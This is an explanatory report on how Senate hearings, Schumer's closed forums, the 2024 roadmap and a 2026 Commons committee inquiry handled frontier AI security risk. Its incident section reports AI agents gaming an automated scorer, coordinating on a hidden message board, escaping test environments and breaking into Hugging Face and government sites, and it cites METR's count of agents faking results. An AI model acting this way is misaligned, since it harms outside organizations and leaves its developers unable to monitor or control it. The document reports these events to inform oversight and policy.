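# How hearings, defence forums and industry meetings shape policy on frontier AI security risk

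## What these meetings are and what risk they discuss

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2023, lawmakers and officials have met these companies many times to discuss what harm the models could do and what the law should require. These meetings are called convenings, which are organized events that bring lawmakers or officials together with developers and outside experts. They include Senate hearings with sworn witnesses, panels at trade conferences and private meetings with a committee's staff. They differ a good deal in what a lawmaker can learn from them and do afterwards.

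### Misuse, theft and loss of control

Frontier AI security risk is the risk of serious harm from a frontier model through misuse, theft or the model's own unauthorized actions.

Misuse is harm people cause by using a model to carry out attacks, for example with malware the model has written or with biological weapons. Developers try to prevent this with classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block forbidden requests.

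Theft concerns the weights, the numbers that training produces and that in effect are the model. An intelligence service that broke into a developer's servers and copied the weights could run the model on its own machines without the developer's classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's security team had concluded by early April 2026 that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

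Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. In the dominant example of 2026, OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, step by step, using tools such as a programming environment or a web connection.

Anthropic names all of these dangers in one passage: the theft of weights, models that hack their way out of the company's systems, and models that someone turns against those systems from outside. The dangers overlap in practice. A thief may steal weights to misuse them. Developers also measure the danger of misuse by giving a model hacking exercises with some safeguards switched off, and agents escaped during such exercises in 2026. The distinction still matters for policy because customer checks don't stop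 a spy from stealing weights, nor does securing the weights contain an agent that is already running inside the developer's systems.

### Five kinds of meeting

A hearing is a formal session in which a legislative committee questions witnesses, usually in public and on the record. Many committees, including those of the US Congress, can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or hand over documents. A witness who knowingly lies to Congress about something material can be prosecuted. Committees seldom issue subpoenas; they invite executives, who usually come. Select committees of the UK House of Commons are cross-party bodies that take evidence and make recommendations but cannot make law. They can also summon people, but they have few practical ways to punish those who stay away.

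Defence forums are invitation-only. A ministry, think tank or specialist publisher brings together officers, officials, contractors and developers, often on the understanding that they may repeat what they hear but not say who said it. This lets people speak more freely but leaves outsiders with less to cite.

Companies, trade associations and conference businesses organize industry events, and lawmakers come as speakers or guests. Companies also use these events to announce news. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI first disclosed at Black Hat, a computer-security conference, on 5 August 2026 that its agents had used a secret message board to carry out the July attack. OpenAI published its full technical report three weeks later.

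A closed briefing is a meeting with lawmakers or officials that produces no public transcript. It suits matters that a company treats as trade secrets or a government treats as classified.

Finally, a president, a minister or an agency can call the companies to a meeting. The meeting may end in an order to government departments or in a voluntary commitment, such as the White House accord of September 2026. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law obliges it to keep. The legislature may be left out of these meetings. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported on 5 August that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc".

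| Format | Who convenes | Who may attend | Power to compel attendance or truthful answers | Record | Possible formal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | A legislative committee | Witnesses whom the committee chooses; press and public may watch | Often both, through subpoenas and penalties for false evidence | Video, transcript, written evidence | Committee report, recommendations, a bill |
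| Invitation-only defence forum | A ministry, think tank or publisher | Invited officers, officials, lawmakers, contractors, developers | None | Programme and some speeches; discussion often off the record | None with legal force; at most a joint statement |
| Industry event | A company, trade association or conference organizer | Ticket-holders, members, invited speakers | None | Slides, recordings, press reports | None; companies may announce pledges |
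| Closed briefing | A committee, a group of lawmakers or an agency; sometimes the developer offers it | Lawmakers or officials, their staff, the briefers | Attendance is normally voluntary; lying to officials or a committee can still be an offence | No public transcript; participants' later remarks | None directly; it may inform a bill or a hearing |
| Meeting called by the executive | A head of government, minister or agency | Invited executives and officials | Attendance is normally voluntary; lying to officials can be an offence | Official statement, press reports | Executive order, guidance, voluntary commitment |

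Hearings are the only format that can compel testimony and also create a public record. They change policy slowly, because they lead to recommendations that a government may ignore or bills that still need votes. A White House meeting leaves less of a public record but can change what federal agencies do within days.

### The incidents of 2026 and the training pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was running hacking exercises on several models to find out how dangerous they would be if misused. The most active was a research model OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back to May. Agents that should have worked alone and offline began leaving each other messages on 12 May, during training, and one reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team saw some of this in late May. When an outage occurred in early July, the leaders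 who dealt with it did not know what the outage meant. Their repairs accidentally wiped the agents' message board, and testing resumed.

By 8 July the agents had a new board. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and over the next three days the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained what OpenAI describes as limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day. On 21 July OpenAI admitted its part in a statement that it later updated twice (OpenAI, 2026).

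OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. Many agents had tasks they could not solve, so they looked for a general way to fool the automated scorer, and Hugging Face seemed a place to find out how it worked. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this explanation. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the exercise, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were among those 198. The effort did not help the agents, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they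 were trying to defeat.

Whether this was a full loss of control is debatable. The agents plainly acted against their developer's intentions, and some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized. OpenAI did not understand what was happening for eleven days after the new board appeared. It began stopping the runs on the day of the alarm, so the clearest failure was in detection. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

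The disclosure prompted searches elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, covers a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, a Claude model had entered the systems of a total of three real organizations. A set-up error had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the model had been told in its instructions that they were not. In one case, 15 real systems ran a malicious program that the model had put online. Anthropic at first judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to model failures.

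Anthropic later revised its view, concluding that the models had read the evidence with a bias towards believing that everything around them was simulated, and had pursued the task recklessly. The company also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The agents' behaviour was narrower than in OpenAI's case, because each run involved a single agent and Anthropic found no attempt to hide. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models developers provide voluntarily, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of AISI's own tests.

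On 25 September OpenAI said it was reviewing several summer incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), agents found developer keys at the Department of Education and reposted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, and neither case appeared to expose non-public information. Transluce, a firm that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. Several other AI companies had by then disclosed incidents of their own. The Medicare portal incident in Australia, which also involved an OpenAI agent, led to a separate inquiry there.

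Both companies slowed down, and each decided for itself by how much. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It reported on 31 August that it had also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning (training by reward for completed tasks) for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold. It acted partly because of the July attack and partly because it had early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its own risk framework. OpenAI began a second pause on 25 September, hours after the disclosure about government sites. It told reporters that it would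 resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which it would judge for itself.

### Why lawmakers depend on developers

Nearly every number in this account comes from the companies or from people they gave access to. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was never on sale, so no legislator's adviser could have tried it out. METR (2026) reports that the outside investigators couldn't try it either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They spent six days on the premises, and OpenAI set the dates they were to cover. Both sides agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the quality of the company's own investigation, which are among the first things a committee would want to know. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, although the investigators stated that, beyond what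 they flagged, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI was more open in other respects, inviting the investigators back twice and giving them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. That was far more than they could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, do much of the reading. They warned that they could not rule out errors or deception in its analysis.

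Victims are an unreliable substitute because they don't always notice an intrusion. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and went public before OpenAI did. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, and might never have known if Anthropic had not searched its records and called them.

Developers also do not always know what their own systems have done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signals that models were breaking out of their test environments. The company acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on 10 August members of the US House sent OpenAI a letter with 29 signatures and Anthropic one with 22, asking how the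 agents had escaped and how the companies had monitored them. Anthropic later corrected the account it had published by that date. An honest answer that week could therefore still have been wrong, and a subpoena would not have helped, because it can obtain only what a company has already found out or written down.

METR proposes bringing in outside investigators earlier and giving them more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst incidents, with the right to run the models involved and analyse training data. Anthropic has partly adopted this approach. Its agreement with METR initially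 runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. But the agreement is a private contract and gives legislatures no right to the information METR receives.

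## The US Senate hearing and private forums of 2023

The US Senate discussed the risks of AI in two settings in 2023. In May, a subcommittee questioned the head of OpenAI in public and under oath. Between September and December, Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held nine private meetings with executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights groups. More than three years have passed, long enough to compare what people proposed in each setting with what Congress did.

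### Altman's proposal for a licence

The hearing of 16 May 2023 took place before the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI industry. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Blumenthal opened with a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words.

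Altman told the senators that regulation would be "critical" and suggested that the government license and test models above some threshold of capability. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were in charge, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any project above such a threshold and could revoke the licence. Developers would have to meet safety standards, and their models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's machines. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit compliance.

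Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman on which models would need a licence. Altman thought the easiest measure was the amount of computation that goes into a model, with a threshold that could change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs or help create new biological agents, though he admitted that this was harder. Small companies, individual researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for others to use and modify, would face lighter rules.

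He told Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, that the licence was meant for systems closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for current models. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. By his account, OpenAI did not yet sell any product that would need the licence.

Altman proposed tests before deployment, which would have left out the most active model in the Hugging Face attack of 2026 because OpenAI never meant to deploy it. In his opening statement, he mentioned licensing the development of models as well as their release. A development licence might have applied to that model if its terms had covered internal testing.

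Marcus came closer to addressing the problem of agents. He wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for medicines, and an agency that could monitor products afterwards and recall them. He told Hirono that he was frightened by AutoGPT, a free program that gave language models access to the internet and to source code. He thought an outside agency should check such products for cybersecurity problems before release.

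### The senators' response

Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared powerful models to nuclear power stations, which nobody may build without a licence, and asked the witnesses whether AI needed a licensing agency too. Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about one. Montgomery resisted the idea because IBM wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI, such as those that affect elections, rather than the technology itself. She preferred to rely on existing agencies, although she later agreed with Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that Congress might need something more specific.

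Hawley distrusted the idea of a regulatory agency because, he said, agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they are supposed to watch. He proposed giving anyone harmed by AI a federal right to sue the company responsible. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade and that existing law had gaps, for instance on mass-produced misinformation. Lawsuits also work best when the harm has already happened and the victim can prove it, so they are better suited to a false medical answer than to an attack on a power grid.

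Blumenthal made the more practical objection that Congress could create ten agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around 'em". At least one later case supports his concern. In 2026, even specialist investigators needed OpenAI's permission and OpenAI's own model to read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

Thirteen senators spoke, and several from both parties favoured an agency, but they spent most of the hearing on elections, jobs, copyright, privacy and children. Near the end Hawley listed the harms he had noted, which included neither hacking nor biological weapons. His office's public summary, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), put election integrity and company liability in the headline. Blumenthal acknowledged the omission, saying that classified briefings on AI "have abounded", that the threats from foreign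 adversaries were urgent, and that the subcommittee would not deal with them that day.

At a further hearing on 25 July, the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio (Digital Watch, *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, 2023). On 12 September it heard from Microsoft, Nvidia and a law professor (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023). That month Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation that combined a licensing body with the right to sue. The framework was the most direct product of the hearings, but Congress did not enact it.

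### Nine forums behind closed doors

Schumer thought committees alone were too slow. Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023) quotes him in June 2023 as saying that committees should remain the "key drivers" of policy but that "hearings won't be enough". He planned a series of "AI Insight Forums", which he ran with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four senators called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. To prepare, they held three briefings for senators over the summer, the last of them classified. They then held nine forums on six days between 13 September and 6 December, with more than 150 participants in total.

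The first forum drew the most attention. Its 31 participants included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers. Later forums were smaller and each covered one topic, such as the workforce, elections or copyright. The organizers moderated and invited all other senators and their staff to listen.

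The forums were closed to the press and the public, and some senators objected. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that technology billionaires were lobbying Congress in private. Hawley refused to attend the first forum. The organizers, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, replied that privacy made for better discussion. They later wrote in their report that they had wanted an "unvarnished" exchange in which experts could challenge each other, and that the forums were held in addition to public hearings.

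Private meetings do have some advantages. People interrupt and correct each other more readily when no camera is running, and a hearing gives each senator only a few minutes with each witness. But some of what participants said did not need privacy. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, noted that his remarks for the forum drew in part on his public testimony that July.

The organizers also published many of the participants' written statements, which could be up to five pages long. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, released by Senator Schumer's office, contains those from the forum on catastrophic risk. The organizers' final report links to statements from 16 of that forum's 17 participants, but to none from the first forum, which had the most powerful guests.

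### Catastrophic risk and national security on one day

The last two forums took place on 6 December 2023. The morning forum was "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, set aside one hour for long-term risks and one for solutions.

Schumer began by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, and gave each person thirty seconds to answer. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, interviewed several participants afterwards. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how advanced AI could escape human control, had put his figure above ten per cent. He thought the exact number mattered little because any of the usual estimates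 was unacceptable. Russell rejected the question because the likelihood of catastrophe depends on what people decide to do. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared AGI to other risks that nobody has shown to be real, such as a particle accelerator creating a black hole.

The participants disagreed widely in their written statements. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) argues that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. Andrew Ng, who runs AI Fund, which invests in AI companies, dismissed such fears as "vastly overhyped" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023). Russell told Miller that the people who put their p(doom) at zero were almost exactly those with money at stake. Russell had himself taken a side by signing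 a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. A financial stake did not always lead people to play down the danger. Aleksander Mądry, who led the OpenAI team responsible for catastrophic risk, made that risk the main subject of *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (Mądry, 2023).

Because no reporter was in the room, the public first heard about this disagreement from the organizers. Schumer told the press that the participants had taken a calmer approach than the experts who warn that AI endangers civilization, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he listed points on which he thought everyone could agree, including that AI brings both immediate and long-term risks. The working group's report, published five months later, was more candid, stating that participants had "varied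 substantially" in how worried they were.

Few senators heard the argument. Miller counted only two at the morning forum besides the four hosts, and they may not have stayed for all of it. Many congressional staff attended, which matters because they draft the bills.

The afternoon forum, on national security, had a very different guest list. Most of its 21 participants came from technology companies, defence contractors and defence think tanks, including Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI. Microsoft sent a representative, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta did not. Miller found only two civil liberties groups and one union on the list, and judged the forum perhaps the least balanced of the nine.

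Schumer opened the discussion by raising innovation and competition with the Chinese government (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*), and Miller counted eight references to China in about 450 words. Most of the technology companies asked for more public money. Matthew Biggs, a union president, replied that Congress would need strict oversight of any such spending. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, warned that intelligence and defence agencies were escaping rules that applied to the rest of government. Schumer named American leadership and greater investment in defence AI as the points of consensus (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*).

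This split separated two groups who were both needed to discuss the theft of models by foreign intelligence services. The companies building frontier models talked about catastrophe in the morning, and the people who knew most about hostile states talked about procurement in the afternoon. Miller's list of afternoon topics includes security clearances and the war in Ukraine, but not model theft. Her list relies on participants' memories and may be incomplete.

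### The roadmap of May 2024

After the December forums, Rounds told reporters that it was time for the committees to step in. Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) reported hopes among industry and policymakers for significant groundwork for legislation in 2024. In May 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group released a 31-page roadmap that set out areas of agreement for the Senate's committees to consider.

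The senators' firmest recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defence AI research to at least $32 billion a year, a target that every participant in the second forum had supported. They were much more tentative about safety. They wrote that companies should test their systems thoroughly and not release any that failed to meet industry standards. They asked committees to consider rules based on what models can do, and to work out when the law should require an evaluation before deployment. They also suggested exploring a centre for companies and the government to share information about AI risks.

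By this point, the senators supported only part of Altman's three requests. They backed better tests and standards for commercial audits, but his proposals for a licence and a new agency had been dropped.

The roadmap also contained several security proposals that went beyond the hearing. Committees were to study export controls on powerful AI systems, define AGI, and estimate how likely and how dangerous it was. The senators came closest to addressing theft when they asked at what point a model would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as the Department of Energy classifies nuclear weapons information.

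Nearly all of this was a request for others to study the issue further. That was likely because the organizers were seeking consensus among more than 150 people with opposed interests, and nobody at the forums had much reason to oppose research funding. On catastrophic risk, participants mostly agreed that more research and collaboration were necessary, and the senators had little else they could call common ground.

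### What became law

The senators endorsed no pending bill in the roadmap's two sections on AI risks and national security, so their security proposals began without a text that Congress could vote on. In other sections they endorsed pending bills such as the CREATE AI Act, which would have given researchers shared access to computing power and data.

One of them does have a close match in law. The senators had suggested that Congress might require notifications about the development and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. The defence authorization act of December 2024 required the Pentagon to report regularly on the approval and deployment of such weapons. This requirement can be only partly credited to the roadmap, because Congress had already asked for notice of changes to the Pentagon's policy a year earlier.

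Much less has resulted for frontier models. By early October 2026, no federal statute required a developer to obtain a licence or pass an outside test before releasing a model. In October 2023, while the forums were still under way, President Joe Biden ordered developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Altman had described this kind of threshold to Ossoff as the easiest. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Congress that had received the roadmap ended that month, its unpassed bills lapsed, and Schumer ceased to be majority leader.

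The closed format was not to blame for all of this, since the open hearing did not lead to a licensing law either. But the forums did take up time. Eleven months passed between Schumer's announcement and the roadmap, which reached the committees in an election year.

### Altman's testimony in 2025

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified again, before the Senate Commerce Committee and its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz. The hearing was about how the United States could stay ahead of China in AI. Cruz asked how much harm a European-style system of prior approval would do, and Altman said it would be disastrous. He still wanted federal rules, but light ones that applied across all the states.

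Altman had reversed himself on this point, because a licence that a developer must hold before releasing a model is a form of prior approval. He had already raised part of his later argument in 2023, when Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked the witnesses what dangers a new agency would bring. The first risk Altman named was slowing American industry so much that China or another country moved ahead. Two years later, that risk had become his main argument.

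Politics is a likely explanation for the change, since the new administration had made its dislike of AI regulation clear and Cruz shared it. Advances in the technology do not explain it, because by 2025 OpenAI was selling models more powerful than GPT-4, the kind Altman had wanted licensed. A sceptic could add that a company loses little by asking for strict rules that Congress is unlikely to pass. Marcus had warned in 2023 about the opposite danger, that large companies might welcome rules so burdensome that only they could comply. Altman's testimony does not show which of these motives mattered most.

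The public record at least lets anyone see that Altman changed his mind. OpenAI published his written evidence from the earlier hearing on its website as *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), and the government printed the official transcript as *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). Altman also spoke at Schumer's first forum in September 2023, between the two hearings, but there is no public transcript of his remarks.

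## The House of Commons inquiry of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went from its first letters to the AI companies to a published report in eight weeks. Schumer's nine forums alone had taken twelve weeks. The select committee scrutinizes the government department of the same name. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, chairs it, and the other members are six Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats.

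### The letters of 22 September

On 22 September the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published letters inviting Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence three weeks later. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) gives three examples of questions members might ask. The first is whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent safety testing, or whether the law should require testing before release. The second is whether they would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, such as a model deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The third is what would stop competition between companies or countries from causing a "race to the bottom in safety".

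The letters contained ten questions in all, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site. Some were about AISI's access to models and training data, and about whether executives who approve a release should be personally responsible for it. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reported that the committee wanted written answers before the session and a reply to the invitation by 29 September. It was an invitation, although LBC called it a summons. All four companies accepted and sent policy staff. No chief executive, head of security or head of model testing attended.

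Byrne wrote in the letters that recent warnings from industry leaders and whistleblowers had shown British policy and international agreements to be "not yet fit for the future".

The committee had more trouble arranging a meeting with AISI, a public body. It had first asked for one in July, during an earlier inquiry into AI and the workforce. Nearly two months later, AISI offered a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". About a week later, the committee publicly called AISI to the October session, as LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI* reported, and de Zoete attended.

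### AISI's tests and the law behind them

The government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Its staff test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, then suggest changes that the developer is free to ignore. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government says AISI's findings lead to real changes before models are released.

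Few governments have as much access to frontier AI models as Britain's. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported AI minister Kanishka Narayan's claim that Britain is the only country outside the United States to see almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office, AISI's parent department, announced that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

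AISI has no statutory powers, and no British regulator can test a model before its release or block the release of one it considers too dangerous. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* attributes this finding to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords.

Britain regulates AI mainly by how people use it, and the data protection, competition and communications regulators each cover the uses in their field. This works reasonably well for products already on sale, but it gives those regulators little to act on when a model does harm during its developer's own tests, as OpenAI's did in July. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers a power to make some AI safety rules. This power mostly concerns illegal AI-generated content, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026). Ministers had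 not used it by mid-October.

MPs had worried about AISI's access to models from early on. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, companies had agreed to submit new models for testing, but by May 2024 another Commons committee had heard suggestions that some were not doing so. WiredGov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* records that committee's request for the next government to name any developer that refused and publish its reasons. The committee still supported relying on existing regulators, provided ministers were ready to legislate if gaps appeared.

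Labour went further in its manifesto that summer, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It made a similar commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, but had introduced no such law by October 2026, as Rough notes. In October 2025 the government was asked in a parliamentary question to assess how mandatory testing before release would affect the level of public risk. Narayan replied by describing AISI's voluntary work (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

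The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill on 14 September 2026, a month before Byrne's session. It was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and whether people can get a remedy when an AI system harms them. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it also complained that developers have too much freedom to pass legal responsibility on to the businesses that use their models. Byrne's committee therefore had a recent parliamentary precedent for recommending a statute, but it still had to make the case about the security of frontier models.

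### The former employees speak first

On 13 October the MPs met in private at 1.15 p.m. and began their public session at 2 p.m. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's programme, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), allowed an hour each for the critics, the companies and the officials, in that order.

The critics were Daniel Kokotajlo, Steven Adler, Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving. Kokotajlo and Adler had both worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI, and Adler is chief scientist of Guidelight AI Standards. Irving had been AISI's chief scientist before he co-founded the organization Resolution.

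The former employees questioned the industry's safety culture. SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, reports that they described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that can discourage staff from raising concerns. The committee later listed weak whistleblower protection among the ten gaps it found in British safeguards.

People who have left a company can explain how it makes decisions, and they have less to lose than current employees. But their knowledge goes out of date. Kokotajlo and Adler left OpenAI in 2024, so neither could say from experience what had gone wrong there in the summer of 2026. Both had also built careers on the view that the companies need outside control.

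The MPs heard from the former employees first and "immediately put" their evidence to the companies, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This order let a committee with no technical staff to match a developer's ask about specific practices, and the companies had to reply in public within the hour.

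At the 2023 Senate hearing, Marcus sat beside Altman and could contradict him on the spot. In London, the former employees had left the table before the companies began giving evidence, so it was up to the MPs to notice any misleading answers.

### The companies disagree about mandatory rules

The four companies split evenly when asked whether AI safety now needed a legal framework. Liam Booth-Smith, a member of the House of Lords and former Downing Street chief of staff who heads Anthropic's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, thought voluntary commitments were insufficient and wanted mandatory rules. Tom Duff Gordon, who has the equivalent job at OpenAI, was more cautious but thought some elements should be mandatory, starting with incident reporting. He thought voluntary commitments alone were a poor long-term plan for the most advanced models, and he also supported an international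 convention.

In Infobae's account, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman of Meta would not endorse a law, but neither rejected one outright. Larter said Google DeepMind's priority was to work on standards. Sherman welcomed the fact that Britain was not starting from scratch, because it already had regulators for particular sectors.

Sherman had given MPs and peers a fuller version of his argument in February 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned him. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* quotes him as calling the British strategy "a really thoughtful and sensible approach". He pointed out that Meta does not build a separate model for each country, and he welcomed more uniform standards worldwide. That gives Meta a real reason to dislike conflicting national rules, but the argument is weaker against a rule that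 requires an incident report or safety assessment that other countries would also want.

OpenAI's support for mandatory rules was narrower than it may have sounded. A duty to report incidents applies after something has gone wrong and does not restrict what the company releases. Duff Gordon could therefore support it without contradicting Altman, who had told the Senate in 2025 that requiring prior approval would be disastrous.

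A month earlier, however, OpenAI had asked for more than incident reports. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* describes a policy document in which the company called for independent assessments and rules on when development should slow or stop. The article makes the same point Marcus made in 2023, that expensive rules can favour rich companies. OpenAI wanted the rules to apply only to the largest developers, which would spare small firms but could still hurt a rival trying to join the leaders.

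Byrne told the magazine Wired that he had wanted the session to expose how far some of the world's richest companies disagreed, and to show that nobody could trust voluntary self-regulation. The MPs exposed the disagreement, but it doesn't quite show that self-regulation can't be trusted, because companies can disagree about legislation and still keep their promises. But the disagreement matters under a voluntary regime, where a company can decline an obligation it considers unnecessary.

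The companies also defended their safety records. Duff Gordon cited OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which he said "hadn't progressed enough with alignment" and did not refuse enough requests. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* took its headline from his reply, which repeated a phrase from the committee's questions.

Giving up a flagship release hurts a company commercially, so the decision is decent evidence that safety test results can lead OpenAI to drop commercial plans. But OpenAI designed those tests, set the pass mark and judged the result itself. The MPs heard that other companies set different thresholds, so a model that failed at OpenAI might have passed elsewhere.

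Booth-Smith told them that Anthropic considered its deployed models safe, though it was still learning how people used them. He saw hacking as the most immediate risk and said Mythos was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month. He accepted that models could also help people make biological or chemical weapons.

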